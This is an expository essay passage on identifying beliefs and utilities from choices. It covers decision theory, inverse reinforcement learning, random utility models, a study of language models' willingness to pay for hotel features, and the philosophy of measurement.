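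Such acts are a considerable problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who likes lemonade more in hot weather, so "lemonade in hot weather" has to be a separate outcome. But Savage's theorem also requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including one that delivers lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold, an option no observer can offer.

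In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed adding hypothetical choices with stated probabilities. The observer could ask the woman which ticket she would take if she knew that hot and cold weather were equally likely. If $10 is equally useful in both, she should be indifferent. If it is four times as useful in the cold, she should take the ticket for cold weather. Once the observer knows how useful the money is in each kind of weather, the observer can infer her beliefs from her actual choices. This depends on people being able to say what they would choose if they believed something they don't.

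Koch and colleagues use a related idea. Their decision-maker ranks combinations of a policy and a population, comparing, for example, one treatment programme in a healthy city with another in a sicker one. If these rankings meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, they identify utility up to the choice of zero and unit. Rankings of policies within a single population are not enough, because many pairs of beliefs and utilities fit them.

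Even when the probabilities are known, a person's bets on events she can't affect don't fully identify her utility function. Suppose hot weather at the weekend adds 100 to the utility of every outcome. This raises the expected utility of every ticket by the same amount, so the woman's choices stay the same. Her bets can show how much she wants money in each kind of weather, but not which kind she would enjoy more.

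### Beliefs in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory

Richard Jeffrey avoided Savage's impossible acts by having people rank propositions, such as "the weekend is hot". A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is given that the proposition is true. Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in the 1960s. The theorem's conditions identify much less than Savage's do. Unless desirability is unbounded, the same preferences can fit different probabilities and different relative gaps between desirabilities.

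In the weekend example, suppose hot weather has a desirability of 1 and cold weather −1, and the person thinks them equally likely. Changing the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, and the desirabilities to 0.625 and −2.5, leaves the ranking of every combination of weather and coin tosses unchanged. For instance, not knowing what the weather will be is worth 0 either way. "It is hot, or it is cold and a fair coin lands heads" is worth about 0.33 with the original numbers and 0.28 with the new ones, so it ranks between hot weather and not knowing in both cases. The ranking therefore can't establish whether the person thinks hot and cold weather equally likely or thinks hot weather four times as likely as cold.

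According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce doesn't regard this as a fault, because he thinks reasonable conditions on preference shouldn't be expected to determine beliefs. An observer who wants a unique answer can add information about which propositions the person finds more probable. Richard Bradley instead gets uniqueness by including preferences about conditional statements.

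Joyce's solution relies on people's reports about likelihood, which many economists distrust. In *What are axiomatizations good for?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) report that economists prefer to derive probabilities from choices between acts because they doubt that such reports are reliable or relevant to what people do. But choices between acts don't identify beliefs without an assumption about utility. It seems better to use fallible reports and check them than to exclude them and rely on an assumption that no choice could test.

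### Unknown competence

A chess player who leaves her queen undefended probably doesn't want to lose it, but an observer who concludes this is relying on a view of how good she is at chess. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could learn both her aims and her competence from her behaviour.

They divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer in their model knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observations can't help. At least three explanations always fit:

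| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Perfectly bad: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Fixed habit: behaves the same way for any reward function | 0 for everything |

The perfect planner here has the same reward function that made the falling stone maximise utility. More generally, any reward function fits any behaviour with a suitable planner, since the planner could be a habit that doesn't depend on the reward function. This matters to anyone building a machine to give people what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

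An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function, and argue as follows:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour.
2. Applying its planner to its reward function produces the behaviour itself.
3. A few more instructions turn that behaviour into any of the three explanations in the table.

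Each of the three is therefore almost as short as the shortest possible explanation. We also can't use simplicity to tell a realistic account of the chess player from its opposite. If the realistic account is that she wants to win and plays fairly well, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before it acts. In the new account, she wants to lose and is bad at losing. This account is hardly any longer and predicts exactly the same moves.

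Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is probably longer than the three in the table, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Human judgements of rationality also vary between cultures and between people, and one person can change their mind about them. This supports their conjecture that a realistic account contains information that isn't in the behaviour, but they don't prove it.

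They acknowledge that a program's length depends on the programming language. A language could represent the right explanation of a person as the single character 0. They exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. This seems fair, though there is no agreed test of which languages are reasonable.

Another objection is that these arguments rely only on behaviour. A habit and a search through possible moves are different processes even when they produce the same moves, so evidence from inside a brain or a program could rule out the habit. Such evidence would be less helpful in distinguishing an agent that maximises a score from one that minimises the same score with its sign reversed, because the two searches are nearly the same computation.

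Perhaps, then, the reversed account isn't a real alternative. If wanting something partly consists in tending to bring it about, a perfect planner who wants to win and a perfectly bad one who wants to lose are the same person under two descriptions. This is plausible for someone who never makes mistakes, but the chess player does make them, and on the reversed account her blunders are her only successes. People reject that account because they assume others are mostly competent. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They infer that humans share some assumptions of this kind from the fact that people often agree when they judge one another. On their view, an observer who already has these assumptions can work out the details from behaviour, but can't get the assumptions themselves from behaviour.

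### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines reward functions that would make them act successfully. They assumed that the demonstrator is an expert, which removes the problem of competence, and that the observer knows how actions affect the world.

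Many reward functions still fit. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, writes the problem with costs instead of rewards. Let c list the cost of being in each state. Let P* contain the probabilities of moving between states under the observed behaviour, and P_u the probabilities if the person took action u instead. If costs one step later count for a fraction ρ as much, the observed behaviour is optimal when

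(P* − P_u)(I − ρP*)⁻¹c ≤ 0 for every action u,

where I is the identity matrix. The term (I − ρP*)⁻¹c is the total expected cost from each state onwards, so the condition is that no other action leads to a cheaper future. If c is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and any behaviour passes. Ng and Russell knew this, and chose the reward function under which the observed behaviour outperformed the alternatives by the largest margin. That is a closure device, since the behaviour gives no reason to prefer a large margin to a small one.

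Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead work out what remains undetermined about the reward even with unlimited data. For example, behaviour can't reveal potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay.

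Suppose γ is 0.9 and someone walks between home, a café and a park. The café has a potential of 10 and the other places have 0. The walker gets 9 extra for entering the café, loses 1 for each further step there, and loses 10 for leaving. Entering and leaving at the next step adds 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Staying forever also adds 0, because the later losses total 9 when discounted to the time of entry. No journey from home becomes better or worse, so an observer can't tell whether the walker enjoys entering cafés or gets nothing from it.

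| Unlimited data on | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| An optimal chooser's actions | Any change to the rewards that leaves the same actions optimal |
| The actions of someone who errs at random in a known way | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing its average |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole journeys | The unit, shaping that affects all starting points equally, and the rewards for steps nobody could reach |

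The lottery row is the von Neumann–Morgenstern result applied to journeys. Random errors reveal more about utility than perfect choices do because, under the assumed formula, how often someone takes a worse action depends on how much worse it is.

Economists had reached a similar result in dynamic discrete choice, where they use a series of decisions, such as whether to keep a job or retire, to infer what people gain in each period. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that potential shaping is essentially all that remains undetermined when the observer knows the discount rate, the effects of each action and the distribution of the noise.

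An extra assumption can remove this ambiguity. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) fixes the reward of one "anchor action" in every state, so that only one reward function fits the observed behaviour. In the café example, the observer could set the reward for staying put to 0 everywhere, which excludes the loss of 1 for remaining in the café. This identifies the reward function if the observer knows that staying put is worth nothing, but if the anchor was chosen only for convenience, others would reproduce the behaviour just as well.

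Some conclusions don't need an anchor. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that a quantity is identified if it is the same for every reward function that fits the choices. For example, the difference in total reward between two journeys from home is identified, since potential shaping changes both totals by the same amount. Skalse and colleagues point out that an observer who only wants a machine to behave optimally in the same environment can often use any of the reward functions that fit.

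Using an inferred reward function in a different environment is riskier than using it in the original one. Suppose a bus has a free seat half the time. One passenger gets 10 for a seat and 0 for standing, and another gets 0 for a seat and 10 for standing. Both expect 5 from taking the bus. If seats become available nine times in ten, the bus is worth 9 to the first passenger and 1 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever an action's effects differ from those in the original environment, for any chosen value, some reward function that fits the old behaviour gives the action that expected reward. Their proof requires rewards to depend on an action's result as well as on the action.

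### What other data can settle

A change in the environment can make predictions fail, but it can also help identify the reward function. Suppose turning left at home used to lead to the café, and the shaped reward function gave 9 extra for turning left, which a later loss for leaving the café cancelled. Roadworks now send anyone who turns left to the park. If the 9 belongs to the action, the walker should keep turning left for it, because the later loss no longer cancels it. A walker who doesn't value turning left in itself has no such reason. The walker's choices after the change can therefore distinguish reward functions that fitted equally well before. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that observations from sufficiently different environments can guarantee correct transfer to new ones even when they don't identify the whole reward function.

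The observer also has to know what the person believed and could do in each environment. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a model may infer a preference for staying at home from people who had no childcare or no usable transport. Asking about these constraints would help more than recording further days at home. Side bets can help measure beliefs, for instance by offering travellers a prize for correctly predicting whether a road will be congested. But the prize must be worth the same to them whether or not the road is congested, or the bets will have the same problem as the weather tickets.

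An observer may also be able to experiment. Krishnamurthy describes a drone that probes an enemy radar with different manoeuvres, records its responses, and uses Afriat's theorem to test whether the radar is maximising some utility function. If it is, the observer gets a set of possible functions, which Krishnamurthy considers more useful than a single estimate. He also discusses how to design a radar that hides its utility function by deliberately performing worse. An observer could mistake this poor performance for incompetence or for a different aim.

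Varied environments don't solve the general problem of competence, because the reversed planner with the reversed rewards makes the same choices in all of them. Giving people a chance to correct their mistakes doesn't solve it either, unless the observer assumes that they choose better the second time. If the chess player's opponent lets her take back the move that exposed her queen, and she does, her two decisions fit a player who wanted to keep the queen and corrected a mistake, but they also fit one who wanted to lose it and made a mistake by taking the move back.

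## How the assumed noise shapes the fitted numbers

Someone who strictly prefers tea to coffee should pick tea every morning, but suppose she picks it on 84 mornings in 100. An observer could call the other 16 picks mistakes, though the picks alone don't show which ones were mistaken. A random utility model assumes a pattern for the variation. Each option has a fixed utility plus random noise that changes from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the option with the higher total. If she picks tea almost every time, its fixed utility must be much higher than coffee's relative to the noise, and if she picks it half the time, the two fixed utilities are equal.

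Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, mention time pressure and options too similar to tell apart as reasons why choices vary. Tastes also change, and the observer may not have recorded something that mattered, such as the weather. If 84 people in a group of 100 always pick tea and the rest always pick coffee, their pooled record looks the same as that of one person who picks tea 84% of the time, although nobody in the group chooses at random. A random utility model gives the same utility gap between tea and coffee in all these cases.

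### From frequencies to gaps

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the best-known version in 1927. The noise in a Thurstonian model follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the probability of picking tea is

P(tea over coffee) = Φ((u_tea − u_coffee) / s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. Researchers have since fitted this model to the answers of language models. Economists more often use the logistic formula, or logit,

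P(tea over coffee) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_tea − u_coffee)/s)),

which follows if each option's noise has a slightly lopsided distribution called the Gumbel. Here s sets the spread of the noise but isn't exactly its standard deviation.

Suppose tea is chosen over coffee 84% of the time, and coffee over water equally often. With s set to 1, each utility gap is 0.99 under normal noise and 1.66 under logistic noise. Doubling the gap lets us predict how often tea is chosen over water. The table adds two less common kinds of noise. Only the predictions can be compared across rows, because each row has its own unit.

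| Noise in each drink's utility | Gap between neighbouring drinks | Predicted share for tea over water |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (equally likely anywhere in a fixed range) | 0.43 | 99.1% |
| Normal | 0.99 | 97.7% |
| Gumbel (the logistic formula) | 1.66 | 96.5% |
| Cauchy (extreme values are common) | 1.82 | 91.5% |

The observer can test these predictions, but telling normal from logistic noise takes a lot of data. In 100 choices between tea and water, water should win two or three times under normal noise and three or four times under logistic noise. If the noise were really normal, even an observer who knew both 84% figures exactly would need roughly 1,750 such choices to have an 80% chance of rejecting the logistic formula at the 5% level. In practice, the observer has to estimate those figures too. If both were really 82%, tea would beat water 96.6% of the time under normal noise, almost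 the same as under logistic noise at 84%.

A good fit wouldn't show what produced the choices, either. Majka and Wiślicki (2018), in *Statistical thermodynamics for choice models on graphs*, derive the logistic formula for airline passengers without assuming Gumbel noise. They treat a route's disutility as physicists treat energy, with temperature in place of s.

### The unit of utility

Doubling s and both utilities leaves every probability unchanged, so we can't use choices to estimate s separately from the utilities. Setting s to 1 makes the spread of the noise the unit of utility. Benavoli and colleagues give each option's noise a standard deviation of σ in the normal formula, so s is √2 × σ. If we set σ rather than s to 1, the gap of 0.99 becomes 1.41.

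Suppose a second person picks tea over coffee 97.7% of the time. Under normal noise, her gap is 1.99, twice the first person's. She might care twice as much about having tea, or she might care just as much and choose with half the noise.

If s is the same for every pair, the model also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps without using any lotteries. In the example, it puts coffee halfway between water and tea. But the same person's choices between lotteries could put coffee three quarters of the way up, and neither pattern of choice rules out the other. A researcher who finds both has two scales that place coffee differently and needs a reason to prefer one.

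### When some options are noisier than others

The assumption that s is the same for every pair can matter more than the choice between normal and logistic noise. Suppose the noise is normal, coffee's utility never varies, and tea's and water's vary equally. Tea still beats coffee, and coffee still beats water, 84% of the time. But tea now beats water only 92% of the time, because that comparison includes noise from both drinks, while each comparison with coffee includes noise from only one.

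Choice frequencies may not reveal a separate variance for each drink. Three drinks give three pairwise frequencies, but after fixing a zero and a unit, the model has four unknowns: two average utilities and two variances. Four drinks give six frequencies and six unknowns. There are more frequencies than unknowns only with five or more drinks.

Unequal variances can even obscure which option has the higher average utility. Suppose a person's utility from tea averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their utility from coffee averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 1. The difference averages 0.2 and has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12, so the person chooses tea with probability Φ(0.2/1.12), or about 57%.

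Replacing every utility u with e^u changes no choices, because whichever drink had the higher number on a given morning still has it. But coffee now has the higher average. When u is normally distributed, the average of e^u is e raised to the mean plus half the variance, which is e^1.125 = 3.1 for tea and e^1.3 = 3.7 for coffee. On the original scale, coffee's utility exceeds 2 on 11.5% of mornings, against 2.3% for tea, and the new scale gives those high values more weight. If the variances were equal, tea's distribution would be coffee's shifted upwards, and its average would stay higher on any scale that kept the order.

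*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) raises the same problem for surveys in which people say whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. The usual method, ordered probit, assumes that happiness is normally distributed in each group and that the answers divide it into intervals. Suppose happiness has tea's distribution in one group and coffee's in another, with the cut-offs at 0 and 2. Then 2.3% of the first group are very happy and 2.3% are not too happy, compared with 11.5% and 21.2% of the second. The second group has more people at both ends, so which group is happier on average depends on how much happier the very happy people are than the others, which the answers don't show.

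Bond and Lang prove that standard methods can't identify which group has the higher average happiness unless the variances are exactly equal. In nine prominent areas of happiness research, they reject the conditions that would allow a ranking without assuming a particular distribution. One example is Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped families leave poor neighbourhoods. Bond and Lang report that whether it made people happier depends on whether happiness has a normal or a log-normal distribution. A log-normal distribution is what a normal one becomes after the exponential rescaling.

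The observer still knows that the tea drinker chooses tea more often, which is enough to predict her choice on most mornings. A host who wants to stock whichever drink gives her more utility on average also needs to know the scale.

### Noise in risky choices

Where the noise enters a model can matter as much as its distribution. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise, against a sure $5. The utility of m dollars follows the standard formula m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where a higher ω means more risk aversion. Anyone with ω below about 0.19 prefers the gamble, so a sensible model should predict that people take it less often as ω rises.

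Under the logistic formula with s = 1, the probability of gambling falls until ω reaches about 0.75, where it is 22%, and then rises again. Someone with ω = 0.5 values the gamble as much as a sure $2.80, and someone with ω = 1.15 values it at only $1.37, yet the model predicts that both would choose it over $5 about 24.5% of the time. An observer couldn't tell from that frequency which person had produced it.

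This happens because the utility numbers shrink as ω grows while the noise stays the same size. The utility of the sure $5 exceeds that of the gamble by 1.12 at ω = 0.5 but by only 0.43 at ω = 3. The noise then determines more of the choices, and the model predicts that extremely cautious people choose either option with nearly equal probability. Apesteguia and Ballester show that this happens not only with the logistic formula but with any noise added independently to the two utilities, for the usual utility formulas and any pair of gambles where one is riskier.

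They instead put the noise in ω itself, so a person's aversion to risk varies slightly from one occasion to the next, and the person chooses correctly given its value at the time. With logistic noise of unit size, the person with ω = 0.5 then gambles 42% of the time and the person with ω = 1.15 gambles 28% of the time. In data from an existing experiment with 253 people, the average estimate of ω is 0.66 under the usual model and 0.75 under the revised one. For the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates are 1.46 and 1.87. The same change made almost no difference to estimates of impatience (0.27 and 0.26), so the severity of the problem depends on which preference is being estimated.

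### When the best option is the one chosen least

In all these models, the option chosen more often from a pair has the higher utility, at least when the noise is symmetric. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, argue that the reverse can be true. In their model, a person deliberates with probability α, and then picks the best available option. Otherwise the person chooses on impulse, with probabilities proportional to a weight for each option, which might reflect how easily the option comes to mind.

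Suppose α is 1/5, the true ranking is x, y, z, t, and the impulse weights are 0.1 for x and 0.3 for each of the others. When x is paired with any one of the others, it is chosen 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1/0.4 = 40% of the time. In a menu of x and two others, x is chosen 31% of the time and the others 34% each. So x is the least popular option in every menu of two or three that includes it, although it is the best. When all four options are available, x is the most popular, chosen 28% of the time compared with 24% for each of the others.

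Choices from pairs alone can't reveal the deliberate ranking in this model, but choices from menus of three can. Under the logistic formula, adding z should not change how often the person picks x relative to y. Here, x gets 40% of the choices when only x and y are available, and 48% of the choices that go to x or y when z is added. The share rises because deliberation always favours x, while some impulsive choices now go to z. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that such changes identify the ranking, the weights and α.

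The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion that x is best depends on what the ranking and the weights represent. Masatlioglu and Vu offer another interpretation, in which someone else recommends the ranking x, y, z, t and the person follows it one time in five. If the weights then represent the person's own tastes, x is the worst option, as one would infer from the raw frequencies. The same data and fitted numbers are therefore consistent with opposite judgements about what is good for the person, and the researcher needs outside evidence to choose between them.

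### Ratios in which the unit cancels

Suppose a hotel room's utility is a sum of terms, one for each feature, and includes b_club for access to the hotel's club and b_price for each extra dollar. A fitted logistic model estimates b_club/s and b_price/s. Dividing the first by the second, and reversing the sign because people dislike paying, gives the willingness to pay for the club:

−(b_club/s) / (b_price/s) = −b_club / b_price.

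The noise unit cancels. The ratio is also less sensitive to the shape of the noise than the separate numbers are. If tea beat coffee 84% of the time and coffee beat water 70% of the time, the first gap would be 1.90 times the second under normal noise and 1.96 times under logistic noise. (With Cauchy noise it would be 2.5 times, so the shape doesn't drop out completely.)

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, use this method on language models acting as travel assistants. Each model chose between two rooms in 240 pairs, which differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price. The results for club access show why raw coefficients are misleading:

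| Model | Price coefficient | Club coefficient | Willingness to pay for the club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.17 | 1.94 | HK$1,874 |
| GPT-4o | −3.12 | 3.72 | HK$1,349 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −13.25 | 9.94 | HK$849 |

(The coefficients are for one standard deviation of each feature, so Gemini's figure is 9.94/13.25 × 566/0.5, where 566 is the standard deviation of the price and 0.5 that of club access.)

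Gemini's club coefficient is about five times Llama's and its price coefficient is about eleven times Llama's, so its willingness to pay, which is the ratio of the two, is less than half as large. The larger price coefficient could mean that Gemini puts more weight on money, that its choices contain less noise, or both. The ratio doesn't depend on the noise level, which scales both coefficients equally. In a study of human hotel guests, the corresponding willingness to pay was HK$437.

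Reusens and colleagues set the models' temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, so they interpret "noise" as variation across the 240 pairs that the listed features don't explain. On that interpretation, s measures how badly the formula fits. When they told Gemini that the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, it chose the cheaper room every time. The noise was then zero, and they could not estimate the coefficients because larger coefficients always improved the fit.

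Taking a ratio doesn't remove the effects of how researchers ask the question. In the first run, the same method valued a room's being listed first in the prompt at about HK$960 for Llama and HK$100 for Gemini. Swapping the order of the rooms cut Llama's willingness to pay for a harbour view from HK$511 to HK$193. Shortening the description of the club roughly halved its value for all three models.

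The ratio also becomes unstable when price hardly affects the choice. When Gemini was told that a company was paying for everything, its estimated willingness to pay for club access was HK$92,562, presumably because the price coefficient was close to zero. Adding three examples of expensive choices made that coefficient positive, and every estimate of willingness to pay came out negative. Willingness to pay is therefore identified only when a higher price clearly makes a room less likely to be chosen, and even then only for a particular wording and list of features.

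### Response times

People usually take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. In their 2021 paper "Time Will Tell", Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed that this pattern can replace an assumption about the shape of the noise. They assume that a bigger difference in utility on a given occasion always leads to a quicker choice, whichever option is chosen.

Suppose a person chooses tea over coffee 57 times out of 100, but coffee wins 25 of the 35 choices made within a second. If quicker choices reflect larger differences in utility, coffee's wins are mostly by large margins and tea's mostly by narrow ones, so coffee might have the higher average utility. But if tea had won at least half the choices made within one second, within two seconds, and within every other time limit, its average utility could not be lower than coffee's, whatever the distribution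 of the noise. Response times can also provide evidence about scale. The exponential rescaling puts coffee far ahead on its best mornings, so the person should choose it quickly on those mornings.

This works only if speed reflects the size of the difference. A person may also answer quickly out of habit or to finish the survey, and slowly because one description is longer. Response time is nearly useless for a language model that answers with a single letter, since it does about the same amount of computation for close and easy decisions. The length of a model's written reasoning might be a substitute, but a researcher would first have to show that it increases as decisions get closer.

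### What a forced choice hides

In a forced choice, the respondent has to pick one of the listed options. Someone who splits her answers evenly may find the options equally good. She may find them incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. Or she may not understand the question. Uneven splits are just as ambiguous, as a choice between two jobs shows. Suppose she picks job A over job B 84% of the time. At least three accounts fit:

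- **One scale with noise:** A is better by 0.99 units, as with tea and coffee.
- **Two aims:** A is better by 3 on pay and worse by 2 on free time. The weight she gives to pay averages 0.5 but varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 0.1. She picks A whenever the weight is above 0.4, which happens 84% of the time.
- **Confusion:** she always prefers A, but misunderstands the question 32% of the time and then guesses, so she picks A in 68% + 16% of cases.

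Observing choices between more pairs of options can help identify confusion. If she prefers A to B and B to C, and guesses equally often with each pair, she chooses A over C 84% of the time, well below the predictions of the normal and logistic models.

The account with two aims comes from Benavoli and colleagues, who show that a fully rational person forced to choose between incomparable options looks like someone making random errors. The amount of apparent error differs from pair to pair. If A were better by 0.5 on both pay and free time, its average advantage would be the same as before, but she would pick it every time, whatever the weights. A model with one noise level for all pairs would wrongly estimate a much larger gap in utility than before.

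Developers often train language models on forced choices, asking people which of two answers is better. Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure "flawed from the start" because people can't report that the answers are incomparable. Their result seems to support a weaker claim. In the example, whichever job she picks more than half the time is still the better one at her average weighting, so a large number of her choices would give the right order for that weighting. The sizes of the gaps would be wrong, and the order wouldn't show that she has two aims.

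Adding a "no preference" option keeps guesses out of the record, but choosing it doesn't mean that the options have equal utility. Benavoli and colleagues describe a model in which a person picks an option only if its utility exceeds the other's by more than some threshold, and otherwise declines to choose. If a woman's threshold is 1 and three jobs have utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 for her, she will report no preference between the first and second, or between the second and third, but will prefer the third to the first. A researcher who coded each "no preference" as a tie would conclude that all three jobs were equal, and her preference for the third over the first would then seem to contradict her other answers.

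The extra option also doesn't separate a near-tie from incomparability. The researcher might be able to tell them apart by improving one job and asking again. With a threshold of 1, adding more than 2 units to job A's utility always settles a near-tie in A's favour. But if the respondent picks a job only when it is better on both pay and free time, no pay rise will make her choose A, because A still offers less free time. Someone who doesn't understand the question may also keep answering "no preference" after every pay rise, so the researcher would need to check her understanding separately, for instance by including a job that is plainly worse in every respect.

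## When a fitted utility function counts as a measurement

For the woman who picks tea over coffee on 84 mornings in 100, a model with normal noise gives a utility gap of 0.99. Even if the noise is normal and every pick was a decision, people disagree about what this number describes. It could be shorthand for her picks, the strength of a preference in her mind, a tendency to choose in certain ways, or just a number useful for forecasting. The standard for calling 0.99 a measurement is different for each interpretation.

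### Four readings of utility

Behaviourists hold that a utility function only summarises choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this view in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008), arguing that economists' evidence consists of choices and prices, and that a brain scan can't refute a model that describes only choices. Ken Binmore, in *Rational Decisions* (2009), warned against the "causal utility fallacy" of thinking that a person picks tea because tea has more utility. On his view, we assign tea the higher utility because she picks it. Behaviourism is attractive because people can make the same purchases through very different mental processes, and an economist who wants to know how a tax on tea will affect sales can ignore those differences.

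Romeo's case seems to show that we can't infer preferences from choices without knowing what the chooser believed. Johanna Thoma replies in "In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory" (2021) that economists need to mention beliefs only to describe the options. Romeo chose death over what he took to be life without Juliet, and his preference between those options can still be a pattern of choice. This seems a good answer to the charge that behaviourism is incoherent, but behaviourists still need evidence about beliefs, which choices alone often can't provide.

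Another complaint is that a summary of choices explains very little. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reports his argument that if preferring is just choosing, a preference can't cause the choice and is of limited use in predicting new ones. One compromise is to recognise a preference only when a person's choices and words agree. Bermúdez objects that this leads to a regress. A smoker who buys cigarettes but says she would rather not would have to decide whether to endorse her purchase or her words, which would already require a considered preference.

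Mentalists hold that utility describes a mental state that helps to cause choices. For Daniel Hausman, a preference is a person's comparison of the options based on everything that matters to them, and it leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs. This is an advantage when beliefs change, because a mentalist can predict the new choice from what the person wants and now believes. For example, Romeo would put the poison down if he noticed Juliet breathing.

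Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue that we should provisionally accept preferences and beliefs as real if our best theories of choice need them, as we do with unobservable things in other sciences. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, objects that decision theory has no single best theory. Expected utility theory requires preferences between lotteries. The rival "priority heuristic" requires only that people make a few comparisons in a fixed order and stop at the first decisive one. If we believed in whatever each respectable theory requires, we would have to accept both accounts. Moscati's objection is a good reason to doubt that we know which mental states produce choices, but a weaker reason to think that utility isn't one of them.

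Francesco Guala takes a position between these two in "Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental" (2019). He says a preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs, and that it can have different causes in different choosers, just as a wine glass and a biscuit are fragile for different reasons. This view fits economists' habit of applying the same theory to shoppers and firms, which have little psychology in common. It also avoids Carnap's objection about words like "soluble", since someone can have a disposition that nobody ever tests.

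Instrumentalists ask only whether the function predicts choices, just as Milton Friedman's billiard player can be predicted by assuming he shoots as if he knew the physics. Moscati gives a good reason not to ask for more. Under a literal reading of expected utility theory, people calculate the expected utility of every available lottery and compare the results. He doubts that anyone does this, even unconsciously, and thinks the psychologists' alternatives are just as demanding. In cumulative prospect theory, for example, people also have to sort the outcomes from worst to best and adjust the probabilities.

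However, Moscati thinks instrumentalism is incomplete, because economists also use preferences and beliefs to explain choices and to work out how to influence them. He calls his own view "as-if mentalism", meaning that this mental vocabulary is legitimate even if nothing in the mind corresponds to it. But Dekel and Lipman point out that we have more reason to trust a model in new cases if the story behind it is plausibly true, and someone who regards the story as fiction lacks that reason.

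People who ask whether 0.99 is a measurement may be asking different things. A behaviourist wants to know whether it matches her picks. A mentalist wants to know whether it reflects how strongly she favours tea, and would call it too low if she loves tea but is careless in the mornings. On the dispositional reading, the number also has to hold for mornings and menus that nobody has observed. An instrumentalist doesn't much mind whether we call it a measurement, as long as it improves the forecast.

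### The problem of the first thermometer

If utility is more than a record of choices, researchers need to check that their method measures it, but comparing the results with true utility would require already having a way to measure it. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes the same problem for temperature in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks is accurate only if mercury expands by the same amount for each degree. Testing this would mean comparing the mercury's volume with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer we already trust.

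Using several liquids doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we mark mercury, alcohol and water thermometers 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, and divide the space between evenly. In nineteenth-century figures that Chang reproduces, when mercury reads 50, alcohol reads 44 and water reads 26. At most one of the three liquids expands evenly, and we can't tell which from these readings.

Chang describes how scientists escaped the circle over about two centuries:

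1. They started with the feeling of hot and cold, which puts most things in roughly the right order.
2. They built thermoscopes, tubes without numbers in which a liquid or air expanded when things felt hotter. These agreed with sensation often enough to earn some trust, and could then correct it. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but a thermoscope gives the same reading.
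3. They looked for fixed points. Boiling water turned out to vary with air pressure and even with the vessel, so they learned to use steam at a standard pressure.
4. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another, without assuming that any substance expands evenly. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely.
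5. Lord Kelvin defined temperature using the theory of heat and work, and physicists used that theory to correct the air thermometer.

At each step, scientists used a rough standard to build a better one, then used the better one to correct the first. Regnault's comparison showed that mercury thermometers gave conflicting readings, so they couldn't all be right, though it couldn't show that air expands evenly.

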